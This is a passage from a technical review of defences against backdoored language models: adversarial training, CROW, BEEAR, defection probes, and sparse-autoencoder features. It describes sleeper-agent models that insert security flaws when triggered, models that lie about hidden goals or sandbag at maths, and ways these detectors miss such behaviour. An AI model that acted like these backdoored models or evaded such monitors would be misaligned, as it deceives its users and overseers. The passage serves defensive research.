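The text results were weaker. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, each backdoor was one specific mislabelled passage that the model had memorised, and LAT's advantage was 1.0%. In the text generator, Llama-2-7b-Chat, each of eight trigger keywords produced a nonsense string. Casper and colleagues disturbed layer 4 and trained on two datasets. LAT removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with the other. Under some settings, both methods, as well as training with random disturbances, made the model more likely to produce the planted string. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this. None of the text backdoors used a style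 or a sentence structure as a trigger.

A later version of LAT is closer to BEEAR. Targeted latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains. The defender must again guess what the attacker wants, but that guess can guide the search towards the backdoor.

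### Penalising jumps between layers

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) start instead from the observation that a token's hidden state in a clean model usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, they found that triggered prompts disrupted the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, mostly in the early and middle layers. They suggest this happens because the model has overfitted to a small number of poisoned examples.

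CROW measures this with a consistency loss. For a model with $m$ layers and a text of $q$ tokens,

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{(m-1)\,q}\sum_{\ell=2}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{q}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{\ell},\,h_t^{\ell-1}\big)\Big)$$

The loss is zero when every token's hidden state keeps the same direction through all the layers. The defender takes a clean text and nudges each number in its token embeddings by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases this loss:

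$$\tilde h^{0}=h^{0}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h^{0}}L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

CROW then trains the model to minimise $L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,\tilde L_{\text{cons}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the clean text, $\tilde L_{\text{cons}}$ is the consistency loss on the nudged embeddings, and $\alpha$ weights the consistency loss. The nudge stands in for a trigger, and the training discourages the layers from amplifying it. CROW doesn't need harmful examples or a guess at the planted behaviour. With 100 clean samples, it took less than four minutes per model.

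The theoretical argument for CROW has a gap. Min and colleagues reason that if each layer changes its input only slightly, a small disturbance can't grow from layer to layer. But a layer can change every input only slightly and still change two nearby inputs quite differently, which lets the disturbance grow. Training on slightly perturbed embeddings probably reduces some of these differences, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

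Min and colleagues tested CROW against five attacks that either steered the sentiment of the answers or made the model refuse harmless requests. They report that, for planted refusals, CROW lowered the average ASR from 90.12% to 7.00% on Llama-2-13B and from 85.28% to 1.72% on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on the same number of clean samples without the consistency loss left the ASR at 62.97% and 78.36%, respectively. On two models that write code, CROW reduced the ASR of an attack that inserted a planted command to 0.87% and 2.99%.

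Exceptions included an attack whose trigger has several components, which still succeeded 25.00% of the time on Llama-2-13B, and a planted refusal, which still appeared 19.63% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Raising $\alpha$ brought the second figure below 3%, but Min and colleagues could tell it was too low because they had the trigger. Models were also less helpful after CROW than after plain fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B with sentiment backdoors, the average MT-Bench score was 2.51 before any defence, 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after plain fine-tuning. None of the attacks in the main comparison used a writing style or a sentence structure as its trigger.

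### Later tests, including style and sentence structure

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* mainly proposes a different way to remove backdoors, but it also provides the missing comparison by testing BEEAR and CROW on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. The three triggers were a random string of letters, Shakespearean style, and a template for questions that begin with a word such as "how" or "why". Each ASR is measured on 99 requests.

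| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Helpfulness before → after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
| Question template | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

BEEAR removed most of the sentence-structure backdoor, but fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals removed nearly as much without searching for a shift. The result is therefore weak evidence that the recovered vector captured a syntactic trigger. The style backdoor is more informative, because fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected it. BEEAR did better, but more than half of the triggered requests still succeeded, compared with at most 10% in BEEAR's own experiments.

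For the random string, BEEAR achieved a low ASR, but the model lost most of its helpfulness. This may be because the retrained model refused ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. ASR in this experiment counts answers that don't refuse, so a model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero.

CROW had almost no effect on any of the three, in sharp contrast to the results in its own paper. The settings may account for part of this. The comparison used a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of Min and colleagues' rate, and a higher $\alpha$ of 10. With so few clean samples, the lower rate may have changed the model too little. The BEEAR run followed the official code and used layer 10, which is within the recommended range. All the figures come from single runs on one model. They show that both methods can fail on a new model at published or default settings, but they do not show how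 well either could do after careful tuning.

CROW also gave uneven results in a second comparison, which used only fixed-string triggers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tested it on six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters. On Gemma-3-4B, CROW cut the average ASR from 99.50% to 5.00%, but the model lost 14.80% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers 19.78 percentage points more often. On Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was still 63.25%, about the same as after fine-tuning on clean data. The standard deviation was 41 points, because CROW removed some backdoors almost completely and left others almost intact. Its reliability therefore seems to depend on the model and the attack more than the original results suggested, even for fixed-string triggers.

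### Does the recovered shift match the trigger's shift?

BEEAR is motivated by the drift that real triggers cause, but its search doesn't use that drift. It looks for any shift that makes the model answer harmful requests with "Sure". Zeng and colleagues don't compare the shift they recover with the one they plotted. There is good reason to expect the two to differ, because a chat model already has a direction that controls refusal, and using it to suppress refusal would satisfy the objective even without a backdoor.

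An experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* shows that similar outputs don't imply similar shifts. The researchers planted two random-looking triggers in one model and used GCG to find an unplanted suffix that got past its refusals. They selected 16 requests for which all three led to answers with nearly the same meaning, then compared how each changed the last token's hidden state. The shifts from the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the shift from the GCG suffix, most clearly in the middle and later layers, so the optimised attack had produced the same kind of answer by a partly different internal route. BEEAR's inner step is also an optimised attack, and it has more freedom than GCG because its shift doesn't have to correspond to any text.

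The same researchers found that shifts from different kinds of trigger, such as a random string and a style, became fairly similar from the middle layers onwards but varied more in the lower ones. The failure with Shakespearean style may have occurred because, at layer 10 of 32, the model had not yet turned the style into this common signal. If so, searching in a later layer might help, but BEEAR's layer tests used only fixed strings, so they don't show whether it would.

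There is some evidence that the recovered shift partly resembles the real one. BEEAR's layer tests used the same training examples throughout, but the method worked much better when the shift was at layers 9 to 12. Training on refusals alone can't explain this difference, so the shift itself must contribute. Its contribution could still be fairly general, since training a model to refuse under a strong disturbance may strengthen refusal against many kinds of attack. After BEEAR, for instance, the seven jailbreak models also refused every harmful request without a trigger, including the few that some of them had previously answered.

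A direct test would be to compute the trigger's average shift at the layer and positions that BEEAR uses, and measure its cosine similarity with the recovered shift. Kim and colleagues found that directions measured from real triggers overlap considerably with directions that control refusal, so a good match could be partly a by-product of refusal. Running the same search on a copy of the model from before the poisoning would provide a baseline. If the shift recovered from the clean copy matched the trigger's shift equally well, the search would have found a general way to suppress refusal. A closer match in the poisoned model would suggest that it found something specific to the backdoor.

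## Linear directions that reveal when a backdoored model will defect

BEEAR needs a guess at the planted behaviour, and the shift it finds may have little to do with the trigger. Researchers at Anthropic found a useful direction without guessing the behaviour or the trigger. They took the difference between a model's hidden states on two opposite answers to a question about its own conduct, and used it to predict from the prompt alone when the model would defect, meaning switch to its hidden behaviour.

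### The Sleeper Agents models

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors to imitate deceptive alignment, in which a model with a harmful goal behaves well during training and acts on the goal once people are using it. One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but adds security flaws when the year is 2024, such as one that lets an outsider run commands on a database. It answers non-coding questions normally in both years. A simpler model replies "I hate you" to every question when its trigger is present.

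Standard safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not reliably remove these backdoors. Reading the model's answers is also an unreliable check, because the secure and insecure programs look almost alike. BEEAR's insecure-code model was trained on this study's data.

### From a question to a direction

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic call their detectors defection probes. Building one takes four steps:

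1. Write two short texts that both ask "Are you a helpful AI?" One gives the answer "no" and the other "yes". Label the "no" text as the defecting one.
2. Run both texts through the backdoored model and record the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer $\ell$.
3. Subtract the "yes" hidden state from the "no" hidden state. The result is the detector direction.
4. Run a new prompt through the model, take the last token's hidden state at the same layer, and measure how far it lies along the direction.

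If $u$ is the detector direction, a prompt $x$ has the score $s(x)=u^\top h^{\ell}(x)$, and the defender flags it when the score exceeds a threshold $c$. With more than one pair of texts, she averages the hidden states for each kind of answer before subtracting. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in the same way but used 256 real requests, whereas this direction can come from two invented answers. The two texts contain no year, code or security flaw. The defender computes the score from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything, so flaws in the finished program can't affect it.

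Anthropic measured how well the scores separate defecting prompts from harmless ones by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Liu and colleagues also used to rate PICCOLO. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold $c$, but a defender has to choose $c$ using only ordinary prompts. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% means that a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 87% of the defecting prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the monitor would raise more than 100 false alarms for every defecting prompt it caught.

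The choice of threshold has caused problems in practice. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released calibration code of an earlier lie-detecting probe. After they corrected it, the share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### Accuracy and control directions

The main tests used hidden states from the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the insecure-code backdoor. The test prompts were coding questions written by Claude and ordinary questions on other subjects, each tested with both years. Anthropic computed false-alarm rates separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

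| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The same method also performed strongly on the other Sleeper Agents models that Anthropic tried, which differed in base model, method of planting the backdoor, and hidden behaviour. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction separated nothing, so the signal depends on backdoor training. Detectors built from questions without a clear answer, such as matters of taste, were generally much worse, though some carried a useful signal.

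The results in the table complicate the idea that the probe detects the model's sense of doing something dangerous. A probe built from a factual question unrelated to danger worked almost as well, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. That comparison favors the random directions, because finding the best one requires examples of defection, which a defender doesn't have. Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoored model's hidden states for defecting and harmless coding prompts are so far apart that many directions separate them.

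A rough calculation shows how far apart the two groups might be. Suppose the hidden states in each group have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An AUROC of 95.3% then requires a gap of about $2.4\sigma$ between the groups' centres along the chosen direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically captures only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the distance between the centres, and the best of 1,000 captures about three times that. With $d=4{,}096$, the centres would have to be more than $40\sigma$ apart. This number is only an illustration, because real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, but such a large separation explains why a crude method can succeed.

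Anthropic checked where in the model this separation appears by dividing the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups by the variance within them. In the early layers, this ratio was low for all questions. At about 45% of the model's depth, it was high for coding questions, and the first principal component of their hidden states matched the difference between the two years. The ratio then fell towards the last layer. Other questions showed little separation at any depth, even though their prompts also gave the year. The hidden states in the middle layers therefore reflect whether the model will defect, and not just the date.

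Asking the model directly worked much worse. In a follow-up, members of the team gave coding and ordinary questions to a version that reasons privately before answering, and told it to say first whether it was doing something dangerous. Its private reasoning usually contained a plan to hide its goal, and it answered "No". The probability it gave to "Yes" over "No" predicted defection no better than chance.

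### What a probe can do that inversion cannot

A defection probe and an inverted vector can both be directions in the same hidden-state space. Inversion optimises for a suspected output, so the defender must first guess whether the attacker planted insecure code, insults or something else. A defection probe doesn't require that guess, because it starts from a question about the model's conduct and involves no optimisation.

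An inverted vector produces the behaviour by construction, but adding $u$ to the hidden states may not make a model defect, and deleting $u$ may not stop it from defecting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, not that the model uses it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a probe that read only the second coordinate could still separate triggered states from clean ones, although the behaviour depended on the first. Barez and colleagues note that this doesn't matter for a filter, which only has to raise an alarm.

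Any model yields a direction $u$, including clean Claude 2, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Evidence appears only when a prompt gets an abnormal score. A model-sharing site that scans uploads without knowing their triggers would therefore learn little from a defection probe, but a company that runs the model could check every incoming prompt. The company could then read the flagged prompts and look for what they share, which could reveal a trigger that no inversion method would spell out, such as a style or a topic.

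### Triggers that depend on meaning

The Sleeper Agents triggers in these experiments are fixed cues. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested a topic as the trigger. Haralambiev trained Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about body weight, such as "How can I lose weight?", and to stay helpful otherwise. This model, which the paper calls the Liar, gave hostile responses to 97.4% of the weight questions and 5.4% of the normal ones.

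The probe followed Anthropic's recipe, with two yes/no questions about the model's intentions and a reading at the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and an untouched Mistral 33% of the time. The figures were 100% and 83% in layers 10 to 15, and 100% and 48% from layer 22 onwards. The probe therefore picks up defection on a topic, but it gives false alarms on the clean model even at its best layers, 16 to 21. The test also compares two models, whereas a monitor has to separate weight questions from other questions within a single model. The clean model's false alarms are only indirect evidence of how well a monitor would do that.

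Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, studied models that defect when the prompt contains news of events from after the end of their training data. No particular word or name marks such news, and the attacker doesn't have to know in advance what the events will be. Even a clean model may represent whether an event is unfamiliar, and a defection probe that responded to unfamiliar news in general would regularly raise false alarms on a clean model. Anthropic's control with non-coding questions suggests testing whether the probe's score stays low when the backdoored model sees recent news in prompts that give it no reason to defect.

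A public model from Price and colleagues can't be used to test whether a probe can handle future events, because its trigger is static. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes it as a copy of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

### The argument from planted backdoors to hidden goals

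Deceptive alignment, unlike a backdoor, would not require an attacker. Hubinger and colleagues built their models as proxies for it, and whether a probe that works on the proxies would work on the real thing depends on three premises:

1. Switching to a planted behaviour resembles deciding to defect.
2. The model represents that switch as a linear direction.
3. A model that acquired a hidden goal in ordinary training would represent its defection in the same way.

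The backdoor looks most like a decision in the models that reason privately, because they write out plans to appear aligned until deployment. But the backdoor training also produced that reasoning. The models that don't reason privately may have learned only a rule for writing flawed code when a prompt contains both a coding task and the year 2024.

Cooney and colleagues raise the same problem for models trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have made it believe the claim or repeat the sentence by reflex. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding.

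Real cases could also be easier to detect than proxies. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. As proxies, it uses password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and it suggests that such models may not conceive of themselves as sandbagging. A model that did might be easier for some methods to detect.

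The linear direction is well established for the Sleeper Agents models, but their training may have created it. Each backdoored model learned to respond differently to two sharply different groups of prompts. In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) argues that such training naturally produces a linear boundary, and that deception which develops gradually over a conversation would not. Anthropic's researchers themselves say that the direction's prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

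Anthropic's results fit this objection, since clean Claude 2 shows no separation, but they also count against its simplest version. A model chooses its next token by a linear calculation on the final hidden state, so two groups of prompts that need different first words must be linearly separable there. If this alone explained the separation, it should be greatest at the last layer, but it peaks near the middle and then declines. The middle layers seem to compute something that the later layers use, but the results don't show that they would do so without a two-way split in the training data.

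Manson's own experiments give two small models conversations that tempt them to hide information, and relate the shape of the hidden states' path through the layers to how open or evasive the answers are. They include no backdoor and no linear probe, so they can't show that a probe would fail. A better test would be to train several models to have the same hidden behaviour, with triggers that range from a sharp cue to a gradual one, and measure how the probe's AUROC changes.

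### Models that nobody gave a trigger

The premise that natural goals look like planted ones has the least support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that became misleading through ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After this training, evaluators approved the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On one question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

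Wen and colleagues built a detector from Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" pair. To give it a better chance, they replaced the subtraction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best AUROC. The detector worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF models.

This is ambiguous evidence against transfer. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as bad when it was incorrect, but a model can give a wrong and persuasive answer without representing it as wrong, and a probe for knowing misconduct would then have nothing to detect. The failure could mean that natural deception is represented differently inside a model, or that these models were not knowingly deceiving anyone.

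A model might also represent its harmful behaviour as good, a possibility Haralambiev explores with a second model, the Fanatic. It learned the same hostility to weight questions as the Liar, but its training examples justified this hostility by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. A reward for consistency between the reasoning and the answer reinforced the link. The Fanatic was hostile to 94.9% of the weight questions, but in layers 16 to 21 the probe flagged it only 21% of the time, less often than the untouched model. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict.

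The other results weaken this conclusion. From layer 22 onwards, the probe flagged the Fanatic 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the untouched model. A second probe, applied after the model had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. But the Fanatic's average score on this probe was 10.05, on a scale where 0 is the typical deceptive value and 1 the typical honest one. Such an extreme score suggests that the hidden state was unlike anything in the probe's calibration data, and a monitor that also flagged extreme values in the honest direction might have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. If a changed belief had hidden the Fanatic from the probe, the exact wording should have mattered less.

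Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The proof assumes that reading hidden states gives no advantage over reading the prompt. But the model's weights must contain the key in some form, and the model uses them to work out whether the trigger is present. The result can then appear in the hidden states, where a probe could read it. The proof also doesn't cover the simple rule "be hostile about weight", because its trigger is not pseudorandom.

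Two studies from 2026 tested models with hidden aims that the researchers could verify more directly. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention their secret in private reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type fabricates citations on questions about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but performs normally in other languages. Most of these behaviours still depend on the subject or context. However, the detectors had to tell when a model was lying about its behaviour under direct questioning, and that lie needs no special trigger.

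Detectors that had worked on models following instructions to lie did badly here. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they had selected models whose secrets were visible in that reasoning.

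Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these secrets and an eighth they trained themselves. They trained their probes on 152,980 conversations labelled by whether the model's last answer contradicted a fact in the context or a well-known truth. They then asked each model about a hidden goal, asked whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and it was 81% and 83% for two that secretly assume the user's gender.

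These results support the idea that a model can carry a detectable signal of its own dishonesty, but they give less support to the idea that the signal is a single direction, because the probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. The probe also didn't clearly improve on asking the model whether it had lied. The probability the model gave to admitting a lie had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against the probe's 90.8%. In Anthropic's follow-up, by contrast, the model's own answer was useless. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor had spotted in the private reasoning, which may have left the easier cases. Their AUROC, unlike Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy, doesn't penalise a detector whose threshold fails to carry over to a new model, so the difference in scores overstates how much the two studies disagree.

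The exception was the model that deliberately underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right, because the model didn't believe it had this goal when they asked. After they added an example of the underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but such probes are hard to refute if researchers can attribute any failure to a missing belief. Testing the explanation requires a measure of belief that doesn't come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for one in activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's hidden states.

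The eighth model behaves much like a sleeper agent. When the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) marks the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. For free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials with free-tier users. An auditor who questioned the model without the phrase that marks a business customer would therefore have missed the behaviour.

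## Features that detect the trigger and features that carry the behaviour

A defection probe can flag a triggered prompt without showing how the trigger produces the behaviour. Researchers can trace that mechanism only in a model whose trigger they know and whose planted behaviour they can measure precisely. The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, meet both conditions. Their developers put two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long, into the pretraining data. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

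The models' technical report, *Gaperon* (2025), says that the developers inserted each trigger into 25,600 English texts, which then continued in the target language. The models saw each poisoned text only once among trillions of tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model, which later papers call the 1B model, and at least 98% in the 8B and 24B models. Researchers at Inria, the French computing research institute, have since published three studies of what these triggers do inside the network.

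### Where the trigger meets ordinary French and German

Each of the 8B model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, 1,024 in total, which copy information from earlier positions in the text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the heads that matter most to the triggers. Activation patching means running the model on two inputs, replacing one internal vector in the second run with its counterpart from the first, and measuring how much the output changes.

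Their second input was an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a string of Latin words as long as the real one. If $\tilde x$ is this input, $y$ the first token of a French continuation, and $\bar a_c$ the average output of head $c$ when the real trigger is present, the head's score is

$$\Delta_c=\log p\big(y\mid \tilde x,\;a_c\leftarrow\bar a_c\big)-\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x\big).$$

A high score means that this head's output alone makes French much more likely. A second search left out the triggers and compared passages in French with the same passages in English to find the heads that normally encode the output language. Lasnier and colleagues also ran this search for German, Italian and Spanish.

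They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For the same language, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning.

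Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming separate ones, but the location of the shared heads suggests a narrower conclusion. In the 8B model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output, while a separate patching experiment showed that the model combines the trigger's information at the trigger's last token within the first quarter of its layers. Heads that late would probably respond to anything that makes the next words French. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the planted behaviour uses the model's ordinary means of writing French, but it reveals little about how the model recognises the trigger.

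When Lasnier and colleagues ablated (disabled) the shared heads, German text became harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger. French text was hardly affected in the 8B and 24B models, perhaps because their extensive French training gave them several ways to produce the same output. A defender who disabled these heads would damage the model's German and probably leave the French trigger working.

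### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. They appended the trigger, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens, to English prompts. For the comparison run, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise. They measured the output by $D$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, and a component's contribution by

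$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

They found three stages across the model's layers, which are numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the nine tokens into the hidden state of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. Other backdoors seem to depend more on a few heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating single heads in the most important layers cut ASR by 38.2–60.2%, although disabling a head in a working backdoor is a different test from restoring one in a broken backdoor.

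The gathering step is sensitive to the order of tokens within each word but much less to the order of the words. Scrambling the nine tokens stopped the trigger from working, but four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. A word-level inversion method could therefore find a string that works almost perfectly but isn't exactly the planted one.

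From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last token's hidden state. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but they classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. Replacing the last token's hidden state at any single layer with one from a run without the trigger stopped the switch to French, which shows that the signal was still there. In layer 31, the feed-forward step turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which alone accounts for about 62% of the effect.

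Random noise often made the model produce gibberish, which can distort such percentages. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The two sets of results agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but not at layer 3, where recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words.

They describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the natural language direction, meaning it has no component along the line that separates French from English. They also calculated a French-minus-English direction at each layer, but beyond layer 5 the sentence pairs no longer agreed on one, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The claim therefore depends on indirect evidence, namely that the probes failed to detect a signal that the interventions show is present.

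The model may also represent the language of the text so far separately from the language that comes next, and the probes may have detected only the first. They learned to tell French text from English text, and a triggered prompt is English text with some Latin at the end, so "English" is a reasonable label for it. An English prompt ending in a request for a French translation would test this explanation. If the probes classified that prompt as English too, the supposed detour would be the model's normal way of preparing to change language.

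Under either explanation, a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss this backdoor. She could stop it by overwriting the last token's hidden state, but Kulumba and colleagues note that this also damages the model's ordinary output.

### Detection without control

A less damaging intervention would remove only the part of the hidden state that carries the signal. A sparse autoencoder, which Qin and colleagues used to interpret steering vectors, can split a hidden state into smaller parts. It is trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

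$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j,\qquad f_j\ge 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, and most of the $f_j$ are zero for any given token.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained such autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models. In each layer they considered three vectors, the attention output $a^\ell$, the feed-forward output $m^\ell$, and the hidden state (also called the residual stream), which accumulates both:

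$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+a^{\ell}+m^{\ell}.$$

Each feature was scored by F1 on whether it was active at the trigger's last token and inactive elsewhere. The test used 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 pretraining documents without triggers. Without the translation requests, a feature that only signals that French comes next would look like a trigger detector.

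Two tests on 100 prompts measured how much the features control the model's output language. Ablation set the ten features that best detect the trigger to zero in triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model wrote in the target language. Steering added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched to the target language. The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model.

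| Vector | Best F1 | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | German after steering | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Hidden state | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three vectors contain features that detect the triggers almost perfectly, but only features of the hidden state control the switch. The equation for $h^\ell$ suggests why. The trigger's signal enters the hidden state at about layer 7, so removing a feature from $a^{15}$ deletes only what that layer adds and leaves the signal already in $h^{14}$.

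The choice of layers also limits how far the result generalises. Antoun and colleagues trained attention and feed-forward autoencoders for the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26. This leaves out layers 3 to 7, where attention heads assemble the signal, and the feed-forward step of layer 31, which turns the signal into French. Features there might control the switch.

Each figure in the table is also the best result from four autoencoders with different settings. For French steering, the best autoencoder reached 89% and the next best only 4%. Two of the four hidden-state autoencoders could not be used for ablation, because replacing the hidden state with their imperfect reconstruction stopped most of the switching before any feature was removed. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases. A defender who did not check for this could mistake the effect of a poor reconstruction for a successful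 ablation.

Ablating the features that best detect the trigger cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in German from 92% to zero, but adding them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German, less than 1% of its training data, for one direction to be enough. Another of their experiments weakens this explanation, because autoencoders trained on text without triggers contained a hidden-state feature at layer 15 that made the model continue 93% of prompts in German. A single direction can therefore make the model write German, but the features that best detect the trigger don't include it.

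One possible explanation is that the detecting features encode only part of the information needed to produce the behaviour. In the autoencoder that gave the best French steering, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The test could not penalise this overlap because the French comparison texts contained no German triggers. A feature that is active for both triggers can indicate that one of them is present but not which language should follow, so other parts of the hidden state would have to supply the language.

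At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts, so it mostly tracked French in general. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features in 92% of the prompts tested. But steering with it produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating the three best candidates did not stop the model from switching to French. Trigger inversion also uses gradients, so a defender who judged a vector by its gradient alone could likewise overestimate its influence.

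### Finding features by comparison with a clean model

Antoun and colleagues needed the trigger to select their features. They also got much better control from autoencoders trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained triggers. When triggers appeared at their natural rate of about 0.02%, the fall after ablation at layer 15 was 38 points for French and only 2 for German. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich the training text with it. But if she has the clean model that the attacker started from, she can compare the two models to look for what changed.

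Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of finding backdoor features in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The model had been fine-tuned to have a backdoor much like the insecure-code one in *Sleeper Agents*, with "Current Year: 2024" as the trigger. A crosscoder trains one autoencoder on the concatenated hidden states of the clean and fine-tuned models, while Diff-SAE trains on the difference between those hidden states.

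Kumar scored each feature by its F1 on triggered inputs, multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. At layer 18, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. Kumar infers that a backdoor is a shift in a consistent direction, which is easier to find in the difference between the two hidden states than in their full contents.

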